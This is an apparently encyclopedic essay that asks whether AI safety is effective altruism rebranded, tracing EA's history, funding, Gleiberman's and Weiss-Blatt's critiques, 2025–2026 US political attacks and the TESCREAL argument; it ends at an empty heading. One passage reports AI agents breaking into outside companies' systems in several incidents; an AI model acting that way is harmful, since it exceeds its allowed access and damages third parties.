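# Is AI safety effective altruism under another name? The charge, the evidence and the replies

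## How effective altruism and AI safety became connected

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began between about 2009 and 2011. Its members use evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. AI safety is research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. The two have shared staff, donors and ideas for more than a decade, and some critics now say AI safety is EA under another name. In September 2026 this charge reached the top of the US government. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026), and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said EA-linked organisations belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

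Critics on the left and inside the movement also make the charge, for quite different reasons. How true each version is depends partly on who first took up the worry about AI and who later funded work on it.

### Charities, careers and a name

Effective altruism grew out of attempts to compare charities. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell to find out which charities achieve the most with a donor's money. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named for the rough number of hours in a working life.

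The movement got its name only in December 2011, when the two Oxford projects needed a legal umbrella and seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had not meant the phrase for the public, but it spread anyway. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, defines effective altruism as the project of working out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and then acting on the answer. He tentatively takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition mentions neither poverty nor AI, so the movement's causes could change a great deal while its method stayed the same.

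### The test for choosing a cause

To choose between causes, effective altruists ask how large a problem is (importance, or scale), how little effort already goes into it (neglectedness) and how far extra effort would get (tractability, or solvability). Karnofsky worked out this test around 2013, by an account on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Lead poisoning makes a plain example. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, it kills more than 1.5 million people a year, yet until 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it, about a hundredth of what went to diseases with a similar toll. The problem also responds to action. After researchers found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric in 2019 and the authorities stepped in, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%. (Coefficient Giving is the grantmaker that Karnofsky co-founded as Open Philanthropy; it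 changed its name in November 2025.)

80,000 Hours turned the test into arithmetic. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that an extra dollar does is the product of three ratios:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

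These stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Problems differ so much that the scores are logarithmic. Two extra points mean a factor of ten, and the scores are added instead of multiplied. A problem that receives $10 million a year gets eight points for neglectedness, and one that receives $100 billion gets none. If the two problems were equally large and equally solvable, an extra dollar would do ten thousand times as much good on the first.

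Scale is harder to score, because it requires comparing the value of very different benefits. 80,000 Hours gives a 0.1% cut in the risk of human extinction the same score as curing cancer, and a 1% cut the same score as ending extreme poverty. It calls these trade-offs extremely uncertain and warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it. The trade-offs largely determine where AI ranks on the list.

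### How the far future moved AI up the list

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists start from the premise that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever that person lives. If humanity survives, the people still to come could vastly outnumber those alive now. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, and a disaster that permanently ruined humanity's prospects would take away much of what would make them worth living. Philosophers call both kinds of danger existential risks. It seems to follow that even a small cut in existential risk can outweigh a large and certain benefit to people living today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn this conclusion in his essay "Astronomical Waste" years before the vote in Oxford.

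A separate empirical claim connects this argument to AI: that AI is among the more likely causes of such a disaster, and that hardly anyone is working to prevent it. A person can accept the moral premises and reject that claim, or worry about AI killing people alive today without being a longtermist.

80,000 Hours takes the longtermist view when it scores the scale of a problem. In 2016, AI risk ranked first among its ten recommended causes and health in developing countries ranked last. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* puts the gap between them at over six points, or more than a thousandfold, though readers could change the assumptions and see how the order changed.

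Rankings like this troubled some sympathetic observers. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, attended an EA conference in 2015 and wrote that a movement once mostly about global poverty was turning to computer science research. In a passage that Philanthropy Daily (2015) reprinted, he set out the arithmetic by which an immeasurably small cut in extinction risk does more good than preventing the genocide of a billion people. By that reasoning, almost any project that claimed to reduce extinction risk would do more good than almost any ordinary charity. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so huge that one ought to hand over one's wallet, however unlikely the story.

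The usual reply is that the case for working on AI risk does not depend on tiny probabilities. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years. The term means AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This only partly answers the objection, because the 10% was the chance that the technology would arrive. Karnofsky's impression was that the overall likelihood of a globally catastrophic accident was not high.

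### An older line of descent

AI safety also has roots outside charity. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to transhumanism, a movement that welcomes the prospect of a "post-human" future. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans. Its staff then realised that such a system might do enormous harm, up to human extinction, and from 2005 they worked on preventing that. The organisation is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, mainly with a donation from an entrepreneur, as The Decoder reported in *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate, but his institute couldn't survive academia*. Both institutes were founded before Giving What We Can, and people were already worried about dangerous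 AI before either existed.

A subculture of "rationalists", people interested in reasoning better, grew up around Yudkowsky's blog posts and met on the website LessWrong. The investor Peter Thiel was the institute's lead donor. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Thiel became the company's first investor. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also begins its sketch of the field with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's later course.

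Effective altruism and AI safety were never fully separate, though. In January 2003 someone wrote an entry headed "EffectiveAltruism" on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list in Yudkowsky's circle, and gave work on the singularity as the best-known example of effective altruism. Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, was later a senior research fellow at Bostrom's institute.

### How the two lines met

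Karnofsky's change of mind is probably the best-documented point of contact, because he described it at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). In 2007 he met several people he later called "pre-effective-altruists", who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas. He found the ideas fascinating but kept his distance, because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them and he assumed the experts had good counterarguments they were not bothering to make.

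By 2010 donors were asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. Nick Beckstead, who would be one of the seventeen voters in Oxford the following year, was among the readers who argued with him in the comments. Beckstead thought it plausible that a lifetime of well-aimed donations could lower existential risk by one in a billion, and that this would make them worthwhile. Karnofsky answered that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figure, but that he had none in this case.

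He published a much longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in 2012. Among other things, he argued that advanced AI might well be a "tool", which supplies answers for people to use, and that Yudkowsky's supporters had no good reason to expect an "agent" pursuing goals of its own.

By his own account, Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because of how AI researchers behaved. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field and gathered that their colleagues ignored the risks without having concrete reasons to dismiss them. He had expected computer scientists to pan or ignore Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a standard AI textbook, agreed that matching a machine's objectives to human values was a real problem. The book's critics did not persuade Karnofsky, and none of them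 used his distinction between tools and agents. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, also made agents look easier to build than he had supposed. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 reinforced his new view. He came to see the community's interest in AI risk, which he had once thought a strange obsession, as an early insight.

Karnofsky's account also addresses the suspicion that he changed his views because he had changed friends. He shared a house with Beckstead, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, and he called his social circle a real but relatively minor factor. Few people can judge such influences on themselves reliably, but he had resisted these arguments for years while knowing the people who made them, which is some evidence for his account.

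Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. Only a few organisations were devoted to the problem then, and Karnofsky observed that most had ties to effective altruism. Campos and Schiff write that power shifted in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI's circle towards people from the EA movement, and that Open Philanthropy soon became the field's main grantmaker. They name Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, as one of the three leading figures in that shift, but Scribner points out that Amodei has not identified as an effective altruist. The movement keeps no membership roll, and much of the dispute over rebranding is about who counts as an effective altruist.

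The main donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, whose fortune provides most of the money for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, has funded AI safety for many years and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and for a time effective altruism's most famous supporter, was another large donor until FTX failed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Some early money came from outside the movement, including donations from Thiel and $10 million that Elon Musk gave to the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

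### Four claims inside one charge

People who call AI safety a rebranding of effective altruism usually make several claims at once, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The claim about origins is that effective altruists created the field of AI safety. It would be supported if the field's first researchers and institutes came out of the movement, or took up AI only after EA arguments or money had reached them. The founding of the Singularity Institute in 2000 is evidence against the claim, unless Yudkowsky's early supporters are counted as part of the same community, as Karnofsky sometimes counted them.

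The claim about funding is that effective altruist money sustains AI safety. Testing it requires grant records, budgets and some idea of what the grantees would do if their largest donor left. It also requires deciding which donors count as effective altruists.

The charge of concealment is that people in AI safety hide their tie to effective altruism. Besides showing that the tie exists, a critic would need to find a false statement about it, or silence where an honest person would have spoken, such as when a witness at a hearing leaves out who pays for the work.

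The charge of interest is that AI safety serves donors, a subculture or AI companies rather than the public. The first evidence to look for is a gain in money, influence or status. A gain alone shows only a conflict of interest, which means that a person's duty and advantage may favor different actions, whether or not the person acts badly. Showing more would require evidence that people made decisions for the sake of that gain, to the public's detriment.

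Critics often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of another. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to help launch a centre at Berkeley, led by Russell, for research on AI that stays compatible with human aims. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a repost of a press article, gives the sum and names Moskovitz and Tuna as the source of the wealth behind it. The grant is good evidence for the funding claim, at least for this centre. It does not show that effective altruists gave Russell his concern, since he had stated it publicly before the money arrived, though Bostrom's book may have had some influence on him. There was not much concealment either, since anyone could read about the grant the same year. The size of the grant does not show whether Moskovitz and Tuna stood to gain from it, which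 depends on their investments and on the research that Russell's centre went on to do.

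## The charge that effective altruists manufactured the AI safety movement

The most sweeping version of the rebranding charge is that effective altruists meant to work on AI from the start, recruited followers by talking about the poor, and then paid for the groups that now warn the public about AI. Two researchers supply most of the evidence. Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp when she published her findings, compared what effective altruists told outsiders with what they told one another. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", traced the funding.

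### One vocabulary for two audiences

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that the leaders of effective altruism cared about AI and existential risk from the beginning but described the movement differently to different audiences. They presented a campaign against global poverty to the public and new recruits, which she calls "public-facing EA", while among themselves they pursued "core EA", the transhumanist programme of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, centred on AI safety. She rejects the account that many journalists gave when they struggled to explain MacAskill's 2022 defence of longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*. They knew effective altruism as a movement that bought malaria nets, and they took its interest in AI for mission drift, encouraged by Silicon Valley money.

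Effective altruists used the same words with newcomers and core members, who understood them differently. Gleiberman borrows the term "glittering generalities" from a 1939 study of propaganda, for phrases such as "doing good" that win approval because each listener fills in the meaning. A newcomer who hears that effective altruists are impartial will think this means that a child in sub-Saharan Africa matters as much as a child next door, while a core member will think it means that a person born in a million years matters as much as anyone alive. "Evidence" first means randomised trials of deworming pills, and later means estimates of expected value based on somebody's subjective probabilities. Effective altruists also told the public that a gift to an elite university was a waste when the money could have saved lives in poor countries, but donors inside the movement paid for elite students'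 degrees because those students might help to protect humanity's future.

Because the words stay the same, a recruit can move from the first meaning to the second in small steps that each seem to follow from the last. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge" and connects it to how the movement recruited. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom. In 2017 Rethink Charity, which ran the movement's annual survey, reported that poverty attracts most newcomers and that AI becomes more appealing "with time and further exposure".

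Gleiberman read effective altruists' websites and forums for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and based the paper on 4,836 of them, about a quarter from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a utilitarian forum defunct since 2014. She interviewed no members, because she expected them to be franker with each other than with her. This is a sensible way to learn how insiders talk about outsiders, but a poor way to learn how many insiders agreed, since she gave priority to posts by leading figures and to posts about how to present the movement.

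### The documents

Some of her evidence is biographical. Ord was collaborating with Bostrom by 2004, and he was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he came up with the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped create its first logo. Beckstead co-founded its first American chapter in 2010 and spoke to the press about poverty. By 2011 his doctoral research was about existential risk, and he titled the finished dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

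The posts about what to tell the public are more damaging. In 2011 a high-school student on Felicifia remarked that the project soon to become 80,000 Hours only talked about saving lives. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as "Utilitymonster", answered that this was exactly right. The project should "talk about lives saved with their public face", the leader wrote, and let "hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). If an excellent opportunity to reduce such risks came up later, the leader added, the project could direct resources to it.

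Others gave similar advice. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he cared about the rest of effective altruism only to the extent that it brought more people into "the actual plot". Two years later he argued that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, because sending money to Africa is the only option that immediately strikes people as good. Scott Alexander, a widely read rationalist blogger, wrote in 2015 that even people who, like him, supported AI risk charities agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising organisation prioritised the long-term future, but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

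Some members disliked this. Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the movement, complained in 2017 that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductory articles full of poverty examples. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, thought the core members' interest in the far future was reasonable, but he was uneasy about the gap between their views and the public material. He wrote that, with some exaggeration, it resembled "a conspiracy or a church". By 2019, a guide for members warned that people who came for poverty relief and then attended an event on a speculative cause might see this as a "bait and switch". It advised members to mention a range of causes early on.

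Weiss-Blatt retells much of this material in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* and draws a harsher conclusion. Gleiberman has no doubt that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good, whereas Weiss-Blatt writes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. One of her key quotations is from November 2012, when MacAskill wrote that existential risk dwarfs global poverty "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously", and added that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing. Weiss-Blatt quotes all of this in the body of her article, but in her closing section she leaves out the "if", so that MacAskill seems to assert the comparison outright.

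### Open discussion and changed minds

Defenders reply that early effective altruists discussed AI openly, and Gleiberman's own evidence largely supports them. She describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", but everything she collected from the forums was public, which makes a secret plan unlikely. Beckstead made his case for existential risk in the comments on GiveWell's blog in 2010, the same year he was talking to reporters about poverty. 80,000 Hours had a page about Bostrom's institute in the "causes" section of its website in 2012. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty inspired many of the first members, ended his 2015 book on effective altruism with a chapter on existential risk and MIRI, though he treated the subject as the outer edge of a conversation among philosophers.

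This does not fully answer the complaint. Someone who knew effective altruism from a newspaper column had no reason to search a utilitarian forum, and a speaker can mislead people through emphasis without saying anything false, which is what "Utilitymonster" was recommending. The post also contains an estimate that only 10–15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk. So most members probably did care mainly about poverty, and the public message described them accurately, though it left out what some of their leaders thought.

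Another reply is that a movement can change its priorities, and Karnofsky is the best example. Gleiberman concludes that the founders and core leaders put AI and existential risk first from the start, but Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was publicly advising donors against the Singularity Institute in 2010 and published a long critique of it in 2012. Gleiberman cites a recording of a GiveWell board meeting in January 2013, in which Karnofsky said he had never believed that proven interventions were the only way to do the most good. This shows that the public had misread GiveWell's attachment to evidence, but not that Karnofsky already favoured AI.

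MacAskill's case is less clear. In 2022 he told readers that the thought of helping unknown future people had at first "left me cold", and that he had written the book that would have convinced him a decade earlier. His posts from 2012 don't fit well with that account. In one, he noted with approval that new effective altruists often start with poverty or animals and then find the arguments about existential risk convincing. He may have meant that he accepted the arguments in the abstract long before he acted on them, but a reader of the 2022 book would have thought he was converted later than the record suggests.

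The double meaning could also have arisen without anyone designing it. People trying to do the most good with limited resources will favour malaria nets if they assume that nobody can predictably influence the far future, and work on AI if they assume that somebody can. Two people could therefore use the same words honestly and support different causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism sorted people in its funnel by how deeply they were involved, from "audience" to "leadership". Gleiberman herself assigned poverty to the top and AI to the bottom, with the survey report in support. She had good grounds, but the same pattern would appear without any manipulation if people who think longer about an argument tend to accept it.

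At least one of the documents Gleiberman cites can be read more charitably than she reads it. Oliver Habryka, who managed grants for a fund devoted to the long-term future, wrote in 2021 that the movement should not concentrate entirely on longtermism because that would break "implicit promises that the EA community has made to the external world". Gleiberman takes him to be protecting the movement's image, but he may also have cared about keeping the promises.

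The documents show that several influential people wanted effective altruism to emphasise poverty first in public, that some organisations did so, and that some recruits felt tricked while others did not. One member whom Gleiberman quotes took years to be persuaded about existential risk but "never felt duped". The evidence that all the founders shared a single plan from the beginning is much weaker.

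Gleiberman's work is also hard to use as evidence that effective altruists invented the fear of AI. She argues that transhumanists already had an AI programme in the early 2000s, and that effective altruism became the respectable vehicle for it. Her companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that transhumanists learned to stress the dangers of AI and biotechnology while still promoting the creation of both. If she is right, the worry about AI is older than effective altruism, and charity was a way of presenting it.

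Her list of organisations in the EA ecosystem makes this easy to miss. It includes MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, with founding dates of 2000 and 2005, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Under so wide a definition, nearly all of AI safety counts as part of effective altruism, regardless of who influenced whom.

### "Top down"

Weiss-Blatt's argument depends less on early intentions and starts with how much attention the warnings received in 2023. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she describes how predictions of human extinction spread from the mass media to politicians through lobbying. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had said there might soon be no humans left on the planet, took part in a US Senate forum on AI. Connor Leahy, head of the small AI company Conjecture, did not expect humanity to survive the century, and the House of Lords invited him to speak. He proposed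 a global "kill switch" for AI.

Weiss-Blatt saw behind these appearances a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that effective altruists had given half a billion dollars since 2014. She took her figures from public sources, including the movement's own websites. She added in her article on the bait-and-switch that AI safety organisations test their messages about extinction and a halt to AI development on voters grouped by party, age, education and other traits. Professional campaigns work this way, so the testing is fair evidence against the idea that the campaigners are worried citizens who found each other spontaneously. But parties and charities also test messages they believe in, so it is not evidence that the campaigners doubt what they say.

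Weiss-Blatt has since widened the argument. By November 2025 her map of the "AI existential risk ecosystem" contained hundreds of groups, and she put the philanthropists' spending at more than $1 billion. She concluded that the field was "not a grassroots movement. It's a top down one." In an April 2026 Techdirt article, she accused the documentary *The AI Doc* of false balance for presenting Yudkowsky and Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist, as if their opinions deserved equal weight. Here she is claiming that the warnings are baseless as well as well funded, and the two claims need separate evidence.

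Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, thinks the field is "more fragmented and less sinister" than this. The map includes university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and groups that use similar language need not be coordinating. He has a point, but a hundred small organisations can disagree about a great deal and still depend on the same foundation for money. "Top down" reasonably describes how such organisations are funded, but it describes cancer research equally well, and few people think less of cancer research because it did not begin at the grassroots.

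### The charge in American politics

Sacks brought Weiss-Blatt's research to a much larger audience in November 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The journalist Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he had argued in a post on X that effective altruist billionaires manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Sacks, a venture capitalist who has long wanted the government to leave the technology industry alone, had his own interest in the matter.

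Campaigners for faster AI development then cited larger sums. The Bull Moose Project, an American advocacy group, reported that a tight network of donors around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Coefficient Giving also funds work on problems such as lead poisoning, so its network's total spending is a poor measure of what donors spend on warnings about AI. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told the newspaper that people who push "AI doomerism" do not care that America will fall behind in the AI race.

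In September 2026 the administration also took up the theme. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had just resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the two companies of risking human lives. The post had more than 170 million views, according to *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. After AI agents hacked outside companies in several incidents, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Amodei all called for slower development.

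Trump responded on social media that the fears were a hoax comparable to "Russiagate". "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," he told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Defense Department posted its slogan about Americanism that same week. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", Scribner reported. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics called the campaign a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

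An independent version of the charge went viral at the same time. On 18 September the American blogger Kevin Bass published a long post about Anthropic's finances and put his evidence in a public archive. He argued that the people around the company help to create alarm about AI, then receive the budgets, powers and right to judge that result from it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has always dismissed predictions of doom, shared the post, and it reached nearly six million views within a day. Bass's claim is about these people's interests and has no bearing on where the field came from.

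The following week a memo about effective altruism began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, obtained a copy and reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". (The mention of shrimp refers to effective altruists' writing on animal welfare.) Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the adviser listed Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and her husband, Karnofsky. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without linking them directly to Amodei.

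Amodei has said he is not a member of the movement, which makes him an odd choice as one of its builders. Campos and Schiff give him a leading part in the shift of power within AI safety in 2015 and 2016, but effective altruism had already had its name for several years by then. The family tie to Karnofsky is real, and it raises a fair question about conflicts of interest. Most of the memo, though, concerns whether effective altruists share the values of Trump's voters, which has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. The hostility also extends beyond Trump's side. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

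### From money to artificiality

Without the insults, the argument is that concern about AI is artificial because a few donors funded the groups that spread the warnings.

The first premise is broadly right about the nonprofit groups. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and its spokesperson told Roytburg that it supported work to manage the risks of AI.

Good evidence also supports the second premise, some of it in Gleiberman's footnotes. Open Philanthropy offered university lecturers roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to create and teach courses on effective altruism or longtermism. An essay contest offered students up to $15,000 for a short piece about Ord's book on existential risk, and a fellowship paid young journalists $50,000 to write on the movement's themes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade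 urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The people they supported went on to jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

The charge is strongest when it concerns funding. A donor who pays for the courses, the fellowships and the first jobs helps decide who becomes an expert. When those experts later agree that AI is dangerous, they may agree partly because of how donors chose them. A politician who hears the same warning from five organisations may also think it has five independent sources when all five rely on money from one foundation.

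Even so, the conclusion does not follow. In one essay, the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, conflates starting a discussion with shaping it, stating in a single sentence that the discussion of existential risk "did not arise organically" and that a well-funded network "significantly shaped" it. People can shape a discussion that others began, as donors did when they entered a field that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had started. Similarly, lead poisoning received very little philanthropic money until 2024. Even if more people now worry about it because donors paid for research and publicity, the lead in children's blood is real.

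To reach the conclusion, a critic would have to define "artificial" and supply the missing premise. If "artificial" means that few people would worry about AI without the donations, a list of grants cannot establish that, because it does not show what would have happened without them. Sacks did offer one piece of evidence, a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, any of which could produce such a gap. The question also covered every kind of harm, and Adelstein says people mostly fear cheating, bias and job losses, rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors' message cannot account for much of the distrust Sacks wanted to explain.

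The message also may not have reached much of the public. Until recently, the donors mainly addressed the elite. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, got only about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to the Inquirer. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, spoke of a "massive awareness gap" with the public. But a single paid collaboration with a popular YouTuber brought 1.6 million views, so campaigners can buy attention when they spend money that way.

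Or "artificial" might mean that the people who issue the warnings do not believe them. Gleiberman's documents are strong evidence against this. "Utilitymonster", Yudkowsky and Alexander thought existential risk mattered enormously but advised others to say less about it in public, for fear of putting people off. People who manufacture a panic exaggerate their fears, but these three were more worried than they let on. Critics who cite Gleiberman alongside Sacks are therefore accusing effective altruists both of concealing their concern about AI and of advertising it to frighten the public, and these accusations conflict, at least for the years before 2016.

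The two premises support a more modest conclusion, that donors made the worry about AI louder and better organised and gave it more influence in Washington than it would probably have had otherwise. But donors did not create all of it. The executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 run companies that would lose business from one, and they spoke up after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

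## The charge that AI safety draws attention from present harms

Sacks complained that effective altruists had made Americans too afraid of AI. Critics in AI ethics say that effective altruists have taught people to fear the wrong things. Their field covers harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Unlike Sacks, the critics generally want governments to regulate AI companies more.

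Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, brought this case to a wide audience in December 2022, a month after FTX failed. She had left Google two years earlier in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and says the company fired her. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an essay for Wired, Gebru (2022) wrote that an overwhelmingly white and male movement was now driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. If she is right, people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, have not only drawn attention from present harms but also helped to cause them by helping to build the systems responsible.

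She explained her frustration in Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had told her about an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel called AI the most important thing to work on. She found this ridiculous, but people who thought that way were on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them. Once companies such as Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, she could no longer avoid them and felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

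### Eugenics and the race to build AGI

Gebru developed the argument with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who spent years among longtermists before turning against them. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (First Monday, 2024), they ask why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that outperforms people at most tasks. They trace the goal to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

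Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeds human intelligence, and cosmists hope to settle space and re-engineer the universe. Torres wrote in Truthdig that the acronym began as shorthand, because the two authors kept having to list the movements that people like Bostrom belonged to. Bostrom had taken part in several of them, and his institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

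Gebru and Torres claim that the movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics. In Torres's telling, a first wave of eugenicists tried to change populations by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. Some of them later imagined creating a superior "posthuman" species. From the 1970s, a second wave hoped to reach similar ends through genetic engineering and other new technology. Modern transhumanism, on this account, combined the posthuman ideal with the newer methods. Gebru and Torres also say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people who are trying to build AGI.

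The causal claim is that belief in superintelligence produced the companies now racing to build it. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of a movement whose members think utopia is probably impossible without AGI, and therefore want to build AGI as fast as they can while keeping it under control.

This genealogy is largely accurate. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a prominent eugenicist. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true or what the people who hold it now believe. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now routinely use to look for racial bias in algorithms. Torres also divides the heirs of this tradition into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everybody, and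 "AI Doomers", who think it may well do so. Both groups want much the same future, but they disagree completely about the danger, so their shared ancestry can't be used to determine which of them is right.

Torres also has some evidence about present attitudes, which is more relevant. Several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a political scientist best known for writing about race and IQ. Torres's first article for Truthdig collected the most shocking examples, so it shows that some prominent members hold or tolerate such views but provides little evidence of how common they are. In its guide to the paper, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of this, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to the ideologies.

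The claim about causes is better supported. Yudkowsky founded his institute to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI, and he introduced DeepMind's founders to their first investor. Gebru was struck to find that Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on AGI in 2007, had also written a cosmist manifesto and wanted to create posthumans. But the motives of a few founders do not explain why so many others joined them. An investor who expects to make money from AI does not need a theory about posthumans, and the race would probably continue even if every founder lost interest in utopia.

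The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on either claim. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a system meant to do everything. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree. Roytburg and Miller point out that a 2023 proposal to pause development of more powerful AI had broad support in both AI safety and AI ethics.

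### How forums, forecasts and prizes made a field

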